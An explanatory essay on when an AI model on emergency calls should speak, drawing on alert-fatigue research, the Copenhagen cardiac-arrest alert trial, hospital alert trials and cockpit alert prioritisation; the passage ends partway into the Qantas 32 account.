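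In a cardiac arrest, each second without compressions does some harm, with no single deadline, so it makes more sense to model the harm from delay as a rate of loss, as Horvitz and colleagues did for email. A late instruction is still worth giving.

### Speed against information

Every extra word takes time, so it should be useful enough to justify the delay. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 1995) studied this problem at NASA's Mission Control, where engineers monitored the Space Shuttle's thrusters. If an engine malfunctioned during a burn, they had to decide quickly whether to continue. Continuing could destroy the Shuttle, and stopping early could force it to ditch in the ocean. The engineers' screens were crowded with temperatures, pressures and voltages.

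Horvitz and Barry compare the decision people would make with the extra information to the one they would make without it, and also count the time it takes to read. Information that wouldn't change what someone does has no value, however relevant it looks. Telling a driver "there's a car entering from your right" is useful if they might otherwise swerve right, but not if they would ease off correctly anyway.

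The answer therefore depends on who is listening. Horvitz and Barry assumed that experts would draw the right conclusion from whatever they saw. For trainees, they asked instructors to model a beginner's beliefs, which the instructors did by deleting from the expert model the distinctions that beginners don't yet know. An assistant could use the same idea. Hearing that the father's breaths are slow and snoring may change the dispatcher's decision, but the daughter needs only to know what to do about it. Horvitz and Barry reported that experts and trainees were enthusiastic about their displays, but they didn't measure whether decisions got better.

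### A test with simulated people

Hsu and colleagues trained an assistant to choose when to send a message and how long to make it. They trained it on simulated people, so what it learned depends on how they modelled a person.

Each simulated person does the task in their own way until a message arrives. They understand the instruction at a certain word, sometimes before the message ends. After a reaction delay, they follow the instruction for a set time, then return to their own plan. To find the word at which a message becomes clear, the researchers had a language model write messages and estimate how much a listener would understand after each word. For "Immediate speed reduction needed danger!", the example estimates rise from 5% after the first word to 80% after the third.

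The assistant is a small network that looks at the last few moments of the task. It decides whether to speak, on what topic, how soon the instruction should become clear and how long the message should be, then picks a ready-made message to match. It can cut a message short if the situation changes. It was trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards and penalties.

There were three tasks, and in each the assistant knew something that the person didn't:

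- **Piloting.** The pilot lands a spacecraft among danger zones that only the assistant can see.
- **Driving.** Cars join a motorway at three points without noticing the driver, who expects them to give way.
- **Cooking.** The cook sees only a small area ahead and doesn't know which work stations are occupied.

The researchers measured success in the first two, as the share of runs that reached the goal without breaking a safety rule.

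| What the assistant allowed for | Piloting | Driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rule: speak when the pilot nears a danger zone | 0.00 | not tested |
| Neither speaking time nor reaction delay | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Speaking time only | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Speaking time and reaction delay | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Most of the gain came from allowing for the time it takes to speak. The further gain from allowing for reaction delay was not statistically significant in either task. In the piloting task, the pilot followed 83% of the messages from the assistant that ignored both delays but usually failed anyway, which suggests that good instructions were coming too late. In the driving task, the same assistant started more than one message for every two time steps, and the driver followed only 4% of them.

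The results on message length are limited evidence for longer messages, because Hsu and colleagues partly built that advantage into the tasks. In driving, full sentences did slightly better than bare commands, with success of 0.97 against 0.93, but the driver was programmed to obey longer messages for longer: two steps for a two-word message and eight for a five-word one. In a harder version of the landing task, the assistant began with short warnings and switched to longer messages once the craft was stable. This is sensible behaviour, but the researchers had again built in a reward for length. The cooking task demonstrated a message that works in two stages. When the cook hears "Go down, all stations occupied", he or she starts moving after the first two words and uses the rest to plan the next job.

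### When people react slowly

The most important result for emergencies comes from tests in which the simulated pilot reacted more slowly. The researchers trained some assistants on a mixture of delays averaging two time steps, and others on the exact delay they would face.

| Pilot's reaction delay | Success after training on mixed delays | Success after training on that delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
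| 0 steps | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94 |
| 1 step | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 steps | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 3 steps | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 4 steps | 0.00 | 0.10 |

If a time step is one spoken word, slowing the pilot by 0.3 seconds took success from nearly certain to impossible. An assistant trained for the three-step delay got the pilot to follow 88% of its messages but still failed nine times in ten, because the deadline had passed by the time the pilot acted. The assistants trained on mixed delays did worse. They sent twice as many messages as usual, and the pilot followed about 4% of them. A real assistant could make the same mistake by repeating itself to someone who is slow to respond.

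Such a sudden collapse is probably specific to this fast-moving game, and the researchers didn't vary the delay in the other tasks. Still, any task with a deadline has some delay beyond which no wording helps. Stressed people may be closer to that point than the model's two-step delay suggests, because that figure comes from research on drivers in ordinary traffic, and some startled pilots freeze altogether. No real person took part in these experiments, so they can't show how long a frightened caller would take to respond.

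A designer should therefore plan for a slow reaction instead of an average one. The assistant then has to speak earlier, on weaker evidence, and in fewer words. If the person still wouldn't have time to react, something else has to act, such as the car's automatic brakes.

Aircraft collision avoidance systems face a similar problem, because logic designed around one fixed pilot response can become less safe when pilots respond differently. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer explain this in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, and extend the method to allow for uncertain responses. A 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, had already shown the danger. TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended instead, as an air traffic controller had instructed, and the second crew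 followed TCAS and descended too. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that TCAS could have prevented the collision if it had detected that the first crew wasn't complying and reversed its instruction to the second. An assistant likewise needs to check whether the person is following its advice, and change the advice if they aren't.

### Who sets the benefit and the cost?

LookOut came with default values, and users could change them or set the thresholds directly. That works for a calendar, but the daughter can't adjust anything during the call and probably never thought about it beforehand, so somebody else has to choose the settings for her.

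In Hsu and colleagues' piloting task, the designers deducted 1 point for starting a message, 20 for entering a danger zone and 300 for crashing, and awarded 300 for a safe landing. These values imply a judgement that turning a crash into a safe landing is worth up to 600 interruptions. In a real emergency, the benefit and the cost also fall on different people. The father benefits from an early alert, while the daughter and the dispatcher have to deal with the false ones. The company that made the assistant may worry most about being blamed for silence, which gives it a reason to set C too low.

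*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) separately considers the harm from interrupting, asking, acting wrongly and invading privacy, and allows for budgets set by the user or an institution. It also treats permission as a limit that no expected benefit can override. For emergency calls, the dispatch service is the obvious institution to set the budgets, because it is responsible for both missed cardiac arrests and distracted staff.

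People don't have to agree on exact values, though. Users value their attention differently, and an assistant doesn't know by how much, so *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) reports how highly a user would have to value their attention for two assistants to be equally good. The same method works here. If the chance of arrest is 20%, speaking is right as long as a needless instruction does less than a quarter of the harm of a missed one. Most people could agree that it does without settling whether the ratio is a tenth or a hundredth.

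### Why the probability is hard to estimate

The rule works only if the estimate of p is accurate, and p depends heavily on how common the emergency is. Suppose a detector catches 95% of cardiac arrests and wrongly flags 2% of other calls. If one call in 100 is an arrest, a flagged call has a 32% chance of being one, which is above both thresholds in the kitchen example. If one call in 1,000 is an arrest, the chance is 4.5%, just below the lower threshold, so the right decision changes even if the detector and the sounds on the line are the same. A designer who moves an assistant from a busy ambulance line to a home speaker therefore has to estimate p again.

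The rarest emergencies provide almost no data to learn from. Katz and colleagues estimate about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours for jet airliners, which is roughly one every nine years at current traffic. The designers of ACAS X therefore relied on models of how aircraft move and simulations based on recorded radar data. Cardiac arrests are common enough for dispatch services to have recordings, but a general-purpose assistant will also face emergencies for which it has neither recordings nor a good simulator.

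The cost rule can do worse than a fixed cut-off if the probabilities are inaccurate. When Fu and colleagues used probabilities from an untuned language model, a fixed cut-off of 50% caught 92% of the moments when users needed help, while a threshold calculated from the costs caught only 39%. After they trained the model to give better probabilities, their full system caught 99%, though the training also improved other things. They tested on 233 short clips of coding, writing and daily life, and other language models judged who needed help.

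Checking whether an assistant's probabilities are accurate takes many cases. Among 100 calls that it scores at 5%, about five should be arrests, but chance could easily produce two or nine. The estimates should also be checked separately for callers with different accents, since an assistant could be accurate on average and badly wrong for some of them. Small errors matter most when the estimate is close to the threshold. If the assistant estimates 60% and the threshold is 5%, it should speak even if its estimate is several times too high.

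## Why do people ignore alerts, and which alerts help?

The calculation that justifies an alert at a 5% chance of cardiac arrest assumes that somebody will act on it. But people who get many wrong alerts often stop responding, and an alert that the dispatcher ignores has no benefit but still has its downsides. Hospitals and air traffic control centres have long had this problem, and a few randomized trials have tested whether alerts improve patient outcomes.

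### Why most alerts about rare events are wrong

Suppose that one call in 200 is an emergency, and that an assistant judges 95% of emergencies and 95% of other calls correctly. In 20,000 calls there are 100 emergencies, and the assistant catches 95 of them. But it also raises false alerts on 5% of the other 19,900 calls, or 995 calls. Its positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are correct, is therefore 95 out of 1,090, or about 9%.

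Catching more emergencies would barely raise the share of alerts that are right, which would still be about 9% if the assistant caught all 100. Cutting false alerts would raise it much more. If the assistant wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary calls instead of 5%, 32% of its alerts would be right, and at 0.5% nearly half would be.

Published accuracy figures can hide the problem, because researchers often test detectors on samples with plenty of emergencies. Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, tested a model on Norwegian calls, 23% of which concerned strokes. It caught 81.0% of the strokes and correctly cleared 79.6% of the other calls, so about 54% of its alerts in that sample were right. The emergency centre in Bergen takes about 56,000 calls a year, and probably around 1% of them concern strokes. At that rate, the same accuracy would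 make only about 4% of alerts right. (Iversen and colleagues call their evaluation exploratory, and they had not yet tuned the model's threshold.)

How much false alarms matter depends on the response to each alert. A dispatcher might be willing to ask ten callers an extra question about breathing to find one cardiac arrest, but less willing to send ten ambulances.

### Fatigue, discounting and overload

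People can fail to respond to an alert for at least three reasons, though "alarm fatigue" is often blamed for all of them. Alarm fatigue proper means responding more slowly, or not at all, after exposure to many false or unimportant alerts. A person may instead discount alerts rationally, having learned that most are wrong and that checking them takes time they could use better. Or they may be overloaded, with more alerts than they could handle even if every one were correct.

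*Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) collects figures from earlier studies showing that hospital alarms are frequent, mostly false or clinically insignificant, and hard to tell apart. A 12-day count at Johns Hopkins Hospital found an average of 350 alarms per bed per day. In one intensive care unit the average was 771, or about one every two minutes for each patient. Staff in a children's unit recorded 2,176 alarms in a week, of which 68% were false and another 26% were set off by staff handling patients or equipment. Only 5% led to a change in treatment. Estimates of the share of hospital alarms that are false or clinically insignificant range from 80% to 99%. Nurses in one study could identify only 9 to 14 of the 23 alarm sounds on their unit.

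Fernandes and colleagues also cite a finding that nurses respond to about the same share of alarms as they believe to be real, so if they think 10% are real, they respond to about 10%. This only works if people have some other way to tell which alarms matter, because nurses who picked that 10% at random would miss nine out of ten real alarms. Nurses apparently do, since they also consider how ill the patient is, how long the alarm has lasted and how unusual it is for that device to go off.

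The three problems need different remedies. A more accurate detector should end rational discounting once people notice the improvement, though fatigue might persist. Reducing overload requires fewer alerts, even if that means dropping some correct ones. Overload is worst in an alarm flood, when one failure sets off more alerts than anyone can read. Waiting before passing an alarm on to staff can also help. In several studies, this cut false alarms by 25% to 67%, presumably because many stopped by themselves when the patient lay still. A delay is better suited to dangers that develop slowly than to a suspected cardiac arrest.

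Of the three, overload is the likeliest problem for the daughter in the kitchen, who may never have heard the assistant before.

### Compliance and reliance

People can depend on an alerting system by acting on its alerts, which is called compliance, or by trusting that all is well when it is silent, which is called reliance. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007), an article about unreliable automation, explains that false alarms reduce compliance while missed events reduce reliance, and experiments tend to support this. Lowering the alert threshold reduces missed events but increases false alarms, so people have better grounds to trust the silence but become less willing to act on an alert.

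On emergency calls, trusting the absence of an alert too much may be as dangerous as ignoring alerts. An AI model tested on calls in Copenhagen missed 15% of cardiac arrests. Lee and colleagues report that a later study of such errors linked the misses to misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing and language barriers. These would mislead many dispatchers too, so the model may fail to flag the calls where dispatchers most need help. The same study found that 99.9% of the calls the model didn't flag were not arrests, but this is limited reassurance because more than 99% of all calls in Copenhagen were not arrests.

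### Overrides and repeated reminders

Hospitals mostly track compliance by counting overrides, cases where a user dismisses an alert without doing what it advises. For example, a doctor orders a drug, the software warns of an allergy, and the doctor orders it anyway. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors later checked the records to judge whether the overrides were reasonable.

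| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug unsuitable for weak kidneys | 74–97% | 27–88% |

These ranges are wide partly because each study set its own criteria. A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. They most often explained that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before, which the software may have had no record of. But all five studies that looked at injuries from drugs found more of them after inappropriate overrides. A hospital that wants to reduce harm should therefore count inappropriate overrides and not worry much about the total.

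Repeating an alert that people ignore can take up their time without getting them to act on it. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* (Chen, Cutrona and colleagues, 2023) tracked two reminders in cancer clinics for a year. The first told staff to ask patients about smoking. It appeared when they opened a patient's record, and if they postponed it, it came back after ten minutes or when they next opened the record. On average it appeared 2.7 times for each time staff completed it, and at one clinic 12.7 times. Postponing it took 52 seconds per visit, almost as long as the 53 seconds for completing it.

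Staff marked the smoking questions as done in 55% of visits, but the answers were in the record for only 32%. Faulty tracking may explain part of the gap, but some staff probably clicked to make the reminder go away. Staff responded to the second reminder, to discuss help with quitting, rather than postponing it in 87% of visits. They made a referral to a stop-smoking clinic in 2%, although patients were ready to quit in only 12%. Likewise, when a caller says "yes, OK", an assistant should not assume that she has started compressions, but it could listen for her counting.

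### Air traffic controllers who didn't stop listening

False alerts don't always lead to a "cry wolf" effect, in which people come to distrust alerts and ignore true ones or respond to them late. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records around 495 alerts warning controllers that two aircraft were getting too close. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across five centres. The researchers found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more of the true ones or responded to them later. Those controllers did leave more alerts unanswered, but the additional unanswered alerts were apparently false. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), reports that aircraft were also no more likely to get too close at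 the centres where false alerts were more common.

The likely explanation is that controllers were already watching the same aircraft on radar and often changed a flight path before the alert went off, so they could check most alerts at a glance. More than half of the alerts were also correct, which is true of few of the medical systems in this section. The study covered only five centres, so it could have missed a modest effect.

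Some air traffic alerts are much worse. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances at the centres that handle aircraft between airports. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* describes a West African centre where 313 of the 315 conflict alerts in 11 months were false. About one alert a day would hardly have overloaded those controllers, but they had good reason to discount the next one. The reassuring result from Wickens and colleagues may not hold there.

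It also may not hold for dispatchers. They can't see the patient, so they have to check an alert by questioning a frightened caller, which takes much longer than looking at a radar screen.

### The Copenhagen trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct test of AI alerts on emergency calls. Between September 2018 and December 2019, a model analyzed calls to Copenhagen's emergency medical service. Every second, it estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest from the words spoken so far. If the probability passed a threshold, the computer randomly either displayed an alert on the dispatcher's main screen or recorded the alert without showing it. This method is also useful for testing assistants before release.

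Dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore the alert. If they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately. The researchers then used the national cardiac arrest registry to confirm which patients had had an arrest. The alert was shown for 318 of the confirmed arrests and hidden for 336.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
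| Dispatcher recognized the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 min | 1.70 min |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.52 min | 2.48 min |

None of these differences was statistically significant (P = .15 for recognition). A rough calculation from the counts suggests that the alerts' effect on recognition could have been anywhere from a drop of 2 percentage points to a rise of 7.

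Yet across the 169,049 calls it processed, the model caught 85.0% of arrests, while the dispatchers caught 77.5%. When both recognized an arrest, the model was about 20 seconds faster. However, it raised many more false alarms. Only 17.8% of its alerts were right, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions.

### Why the alerts made so little difference

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and say they should have given the dispatchers more training. Dispatchers may have distrusted the alerts because more than four in five were false, though the trial did not measure trust as an outcome. The alerts are less likely to have overloaded them, since the computer displayed 2,581 in 16 months, about five a day for the whole centre.

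The display may also have been too easy to miss. It was conspicuous but didn't otherwise interfere with the dispatcher's work. Someone who is listening to a caller and typing an address can overlook a message on the screen, or notice it but finish asking their own questions first.

A third explanation is that the alerts had little room to improve recognition. The model missed many of the hardest calls, and those never entered the trial. On the calls it flagged, dispatchers without an alert already recognized 90.5% of arrests. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, based on an earlier comparison of the model with dispatchers, but an increase that large from 90.5% would exceed 100%.

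This explains much of the disappointing recognition rate but not the timing. On average, dispatchers recognized the arrest 22 seconds after the model did when the alert was hidden and 20 seconds after when it was shown. If they had accepted every alert immediately, that delay would have nearly disappeared, so distrust, the quiet display or both must have contributed. The same dispatchers also handled both kinds of call, so if seeing alerts made them better at recognizing arrests in general, the comparison would understate the benefit.

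Blomberg and colleagues calculate that obeying every alert across both groups would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, an increase of 2.7%. That is 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest caught. Many people would accept that trade-off if ambulances were available, but a dispatcher on a busy night might reasonably refuse it. The protocol didn't include a smaller step, such as asking one more question about the father's breathing.

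The table also shows that starting CPR instructions was a bigger problem than recognizing the arrest. Dispatchers recognized more than 90% of these arrests but began instructions in fewer than 65%. Some callers couldn't reach the patient, though about nine in ten were at the patient's side. An alert that reads only "suspected cardiac arrest" does little for a dispatcher who has already recognized the arrest and is struggling to get compressions started.

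Later research has mostly confirmed that such models are accurate, but has produced little evidence on whether they are useful. Lee and colleagues describe another evaluation on real calls in which software recognized cardiac arrests after a median of 72 seconds and dispatchers after 94. The only other randomized trial in their review tested software that helped dispatchers decide which patient should get the next ambulance when there weren't enough. Dispatchers chose correctly 68.3% of the time with the software and 62.5% without it. The reviewers rated that trial at high risk of bias, but it's plausible that advice works better when a dispatcher has already stopped to make the decision it concerns.

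*Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Silva, Pretto and colleagues, 2026) found 59 studies of AI in cardiac arrest, but only three were about recognizing an arrest or activating the emergency response. A newer model might well raise fewer false alerts than the one in Copenhagen, but someone would still have to test whether dispatchers act on its alerts.

### An accurate alert that didn't help

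Testing an alert that is nearly always right can help show whether false alerts are the only reason people ignore them. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested one on 6,030 patients in six US hospitals. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that shows up in blood tests but that doctors often miss. For half of the patients, a pop-up appeared whenever a doctor or other prescriber opened the record, until that person agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis. It offered a link to further tests but no advice specific to the patient.

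Laboratory errors triggered the diagnosis in only 11 of the 6,030 patients, so the alerts were right more than 99% of the time. Prescribers didn't ignore them. They recorded the kidney injury for 70% of patients in the alert group, compared with 63% in the other group, and ordered somewhat more fluids and urine tests. But patients did no better. Within two weeks, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the others had died, needed dialysis or developed a worse kidney injury.

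In the two hospitals that did not train doctors, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of the other patients. Wilson and colleagues think chance is an unlikely explanation (P = 0.003), and the hospitals' death rate before the trial was also 8.6%. They found that extra fluids, the type of prescriber and the number of other alerts did not account for the higher death rate. Alerts may have distracted staff from more important care or led them to act unnecessarily. But the researchers grouped the hospitals this way only after seeing the results, so they treat the harm as a possibility that needs testing.

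Most of the favourable evidence for kidney alerts comes from weaker studies. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, seven of ten non-randomized studies reported better patient outcomes, while three randomized trials were less favourable. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies and found no reduction in deaths, though fewer kidney injuries got worse. A company that compares results before and after it installs an assistant could similarly overestimate the assistant's benefit.

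### A sepsis alert that may have saved lives

The SCREEN trial, which Yaseen Arabi and colleagues ran in five Saudi hospitals, had a more hopeful result. It tested alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The computer raised an alert when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and a change in mental state. All wards began with the alerts hidden, then switched them on in groups of five, in random order.

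HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports a benefit that appears only after a statistical adjustment for differences between wards and periods. With that adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts (95% interval 7% to 23%). The raw death rates were almost identical, at 3.2% of the 29,442 patients on wards with alerts and 3.1% of the 30,613 on wards without, according to Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*.

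Some adjustment is clearly necessary, because wards switched the alerts on gradually during a trial that ran through the Covid pandemic. Patients on wards with alerts were about twice as likely to have Covid on admission, and more of them had weakened immune systems. Without the alerts, more of them might have died. But the result then depends on whether the statistical model accounted for these changes correctly.

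The changes in care also look small for such a large benefit. The trial's estimate is one death avoided for every 206 patients screened, or about 143 in total. Among patients who triggered an alert, the alerts apparently led to about 330 more receiving fluids within 12 hours and about 370 more receiving new antibiotics. It's hard to believe that these treatments saved more than a third of the additional patients who got them. *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality* suggests that the alerts may also have helped in other ways, such as by getting nurses and doctors to talk to each other. If they didn't, the adjustment probably exaggerates the benefit.

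The alerts may also have caused harm. After adjustment, patients on wards with alerts had 20% higher odds of starting dialysis or similar treatment, and 30% higher odds of an intestinal infection that antibiotics can trigger.

### Pop-ups and quieter alerts

An interruptive alert stops people until they deal with it, while a passive one appears somewhere they may or may not look. The Copenhagen alert was passive and failed. The sepsis trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, required the bedside nurse and a doctor to acknowledge the alert, and more than 70% did. Interrupting people isn't enough to make an alert help, though, since the kidney alert was a pop-up and didn't help.

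Passive alerts don't prevent fatigue either. In *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020) studied a hospital in Seoul where drug warnings appear below the line the doctor is typing, so doctors could carry on without clicking anything. Over 18 months, 993 doctors received 2.7 million warnings and left the order unchanged after 61.9% of them. This is towards the lower end of the rates Poly and colleagues found, but the figures aren't really comparable because this one includes warnings doctors never noticed as well as those they rejected.

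The override rate began to rise after about a year. On average, it was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve, and it rose more among doctors who received more alerts. Fatigue would produce this pattern, but so would doctors gradually learning which warnings were useless. Cha and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations because they did not assess whether the overrides were appropriate. A trial of an AI assistant lasting only a few weeks could easily miss a change like this.

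In the cancer clinics, 85% of the smoking reminders that staff marked as done were pop-ups, and the rest were in a quieter list in the same record. This suggests that pop-ups get more clicks, though the clinics didn't assign the two forms at random and the pop-up appeared as soon as staff opened the record. A click was also weak evidence that anyone had written down the answers.

Some hospital software goes further and blocks an order until the doctor changes it. Poly and colleagues report that these blocks can reduce inappropriate overrides if hospitals use them sparingly. A similar block on an emergency line would be dangerous if it kept a dispatcher from sending an ambulance while they dealt with the alert.

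An assistant should hold spoken alerts to a higher standard than written ones. A dispatcher can wait to read a line of text until the caller finishes speaking, but a voice in the daughter's ear competes with the dispatcher's voice even if she ignores what it says.

### What the more successful alerts had in common

The team behind the kidney trial later tested a narrower alert, which appeared only when a patient with a kidney injury was taking a drug that might make the injury worse. Doctors who saw the alert stopped more of these drugs, and one subgroup of patients had better outcomes. The trial had more than 5,000 participants (Zoler, 2022, *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*), and the full results are in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023).

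| Alert | What it asked for | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cardiac arrest, Copenhagen | Send an ambulance and a doctor | No clear change in recognition or speed |
| Kidney injury, general | Nothing specific | No benefit overall, possible harm in two hospitals |
| Kidney injury, harmful drugs | Reconsider a named type of drug | More drugs stopped, better outcomes in one subgroup |
| Sepsis, SCREEN | Assess the patient, then test and treat as needed | Fewer deaths after adjustment, some possible harms |

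The clearest difference is that the more successful alerts led to a useful action that staff had not already taken. The general kidney alert notified doctors of a condition with no proven treatment. The Copenhagen alert was for a useful action, but the dispatcher was usually about to take it anyway. The drug alert identified something a doctor could change in a moment.

The sepsis alert also came with more support. It went to both nurses and doctors, and NEJM Journal Watch notes that the hospitals had trained ward staff in how to respond. Nobody has tested these parts separately, so the training might matter more than the alert itself. Both the sepsis and kidney benefits are also uncertain, because the first depends on a statistical adjustment and the second on a subgroup.

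Accuracy mattered less than one might expect. The general kidney alert was almost always right but didn't help, while controllers kept responding to a system that was wrong nearly half the time. People's tolerance for false alerts seems to depend on how long each one takes to check and what happens if they act on it.

For a suspected cardiac arrest, this suggests a different alert from the one in Copenhagen. The assistant could stay silent while the dispatcher is asking about the father's breathing. If the dispatcher has moved on without asking, the assistant could display "Ask: is he breathing normally?" Asking takes a few seconds if the suspicion is wrong. If the dispatcher has recognized the arrest but compressions haven't begun, the assistant could show the next instruction to read to the daughter.

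## How do cockpits rank warnings and hold some back?

Airliners hold some alerts back until the crew can deal with them, much as an assistant would stay silent while the dispatcher asks about the father's breathing. They also rank alerts, so that a message about a faulty pump doesn't delay one about a mountain ahead. Engineers and regulators have worked on both problems for decades, and accident investigators have recorded in detail what happened when alerting systems worked poorly.

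### Three levels of urgency

The US rule on alerts in large airliners is *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It sorts alerts by how soon the crew must know about a problem and how soon they must respond. The rule has applied in this form since 2011, when it replaced a 1977 version that, according to the FAA, prescribed separate coloured lights.

| Level | What the crew must do | Colour | How it gets attention |
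| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Know now, respond now | Red | At least two senses, such as a light and a sound |
| Caution | Know now, respond later | Amber or yellow | At least two senses |
| Advisory | Know, and perhaps respond later | Any except red or green | Usually a message on a screen, without a sound |

The levels reflect urgency, not how bad the problem is. On the kitchen call, "start compressions" would be a warning and "unlock the front door" a caution. A reminder to collect the father's medicines for the paramedics would be an advisory, which an assistant could send as a text message.

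The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), voluntary guidance for manufacturers, ranks time-critical warnings highest. With most warnings, a light and a sound make the pilots look at a screen, where a message names the fault and leads them to a checklist. Pilots whose aircraft is about to hit the ground don't have time for that, so this warning needs its own voice or tone and its own display in front of each pilot. They should know what is wrong without looking anywhere else.

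To keep alerts distinctive, the guidance also recommends using fewer than ten different tones, a limit exceeded by the hospital ward with 23 alarm sounds. It restricts the use of red and amber outside alerts so that pilots don't become desensitized to them. Each tone should build up over 20 to 30 milliseconds to make it less likely to startle pilots.

Pilots must be able to silence a faulty alert that interferes with their work. But the control can't be so easy to reach that they use it by reflex, and the cockpit must show clearly that an alert has been silenced. An assistant with a mute button needs a similarly clear indicator, or a dispatcher who mutes it during one call may assume on the next that its silence means nothing is wrong.

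### Holding alerts back during a takeoff

An inhibition is a rule that holds back an alert during a phase when it would do more harm than good. The FAA guidance gives three reasons to use one: the alert might create a hazard by distracting the crew or prompting a response, the crew might not need the information, or a single higher-level alert might be able to replace several caused by the same failure. The guidance lists takeoff and landing as phases that may need inhibitions. It doesn't specify speeds or heights, but manufacturers should show that delaying an alert doesn't reduce safety.

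Suppose a manufacturer holds back cautions and advisories from 80 knots until the aircraft is 400 feet up (these numbers are invented). On this takeoff, the crew can stop on the runway from any speed up to 140 knots, but above that they have to continue the takeoff.

| Point in the takeoff | What happens | What the crew sees and hears | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 knots | The air conditioning fails | A caution at once | Stopping is easy |
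| 110 knots | The air conditioning fails | Nothing yet | Braking hard at this speed is riskier than the fault |
| 110 knots | An engine catches fire | A warning at once | The fire justifies stopping, and there is still room |
| 150 knots | A generator fails | Nothing yet | The crew can't stop, and lifting off needs their attention |
| 150 knots | The wind shifts dangerously | A warning at once | It changes how they must fly in the next few seconds |
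| 400 feet | The earlier faults persist | The delayed cautions | The crew can now deal with them |

The air-conditioning message arrives perhaps half a minute late, which does almost no harm. Showing it at 110 knots could have been very dangerous, because the pilots are ready to stop if anything goes wrong, and a sudden amber light might be enough to make them abandon the takeoff.

An inhibition settles the trade-off described earlier for a whole phase of flight, before the flight begins. The resulting rule is easier for pilots to learn and engineers to test than a threshold that changes every second. It also depends on knowing the phase, which an aircraft can work out from its speed and height. An assistant on a phone would have to work out from sounds whether the daughter is giving the address, moving her father or pressing on his chest. If it guesses wrong, it may hold back a message she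 needs.

### When two alerts compete for the same ears

Pilots can't follow two voices at once, so the guidance recommends playing one sound at a time, starting with time-critical warnings, then other warnings, then cautions, then advisories. The order can change with the situation. For example, near dangerous terrain, the terrain warning comes before other warnings.

An alert should normally finish before the next one begins, but it must break off if waiting would delay an urgent response. For example, if the system detects high ground ahead while announcing a caution about a fault, it cuts the caution short and calls "pull up". Once the aircraft is clear of the high ground, the system may repeat the caution if the fault is still there. If both alerts need immediate attention, the interrupted one has to reach the crew another way, such as on a screen.

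An assistant can copy most of this. If the father stops breathing while the assistant is telling his daughter that the ambulance is four minutes away, it should stop mid-sentence and tell her what to do. Before it repeats the arrival time, it should check it again, because the ambulance may now be two minutes away.

Cockpit ranking covers only the sounds the aircraft makes, but on an emergency call the assistant competes mainly with the dispatcher. The Überlingen collision showed how dangerous it is for a person and a machine to give conflicting instructions. Before any call, a dispatch service should decide whose instructions the caller will follow, and the simplest option is to let only the dispatcher speak.

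According to the guidance, a voice warning about a time-critical danger should continue until the danger has passed, unless it interferes with the crew's response. An assistant that repeats "push harder" every few seconds during CPR could similarly drown out the dispatcher's counting.

### Qantas 32: more messages than anyone could use

Ranking works when there are only a few alerts, but in an alarm flood even the highest-priority alerts may be too many to handle. On 4 November 2010, an engine on an Airbus A380 burst about four minutes after the aircraft left Singapore with 469 people on board. The ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, found that the debris had damaged about 650 wires. The screen that lists faults and procedures first showed an overheating turbine, then many problems with other systems.

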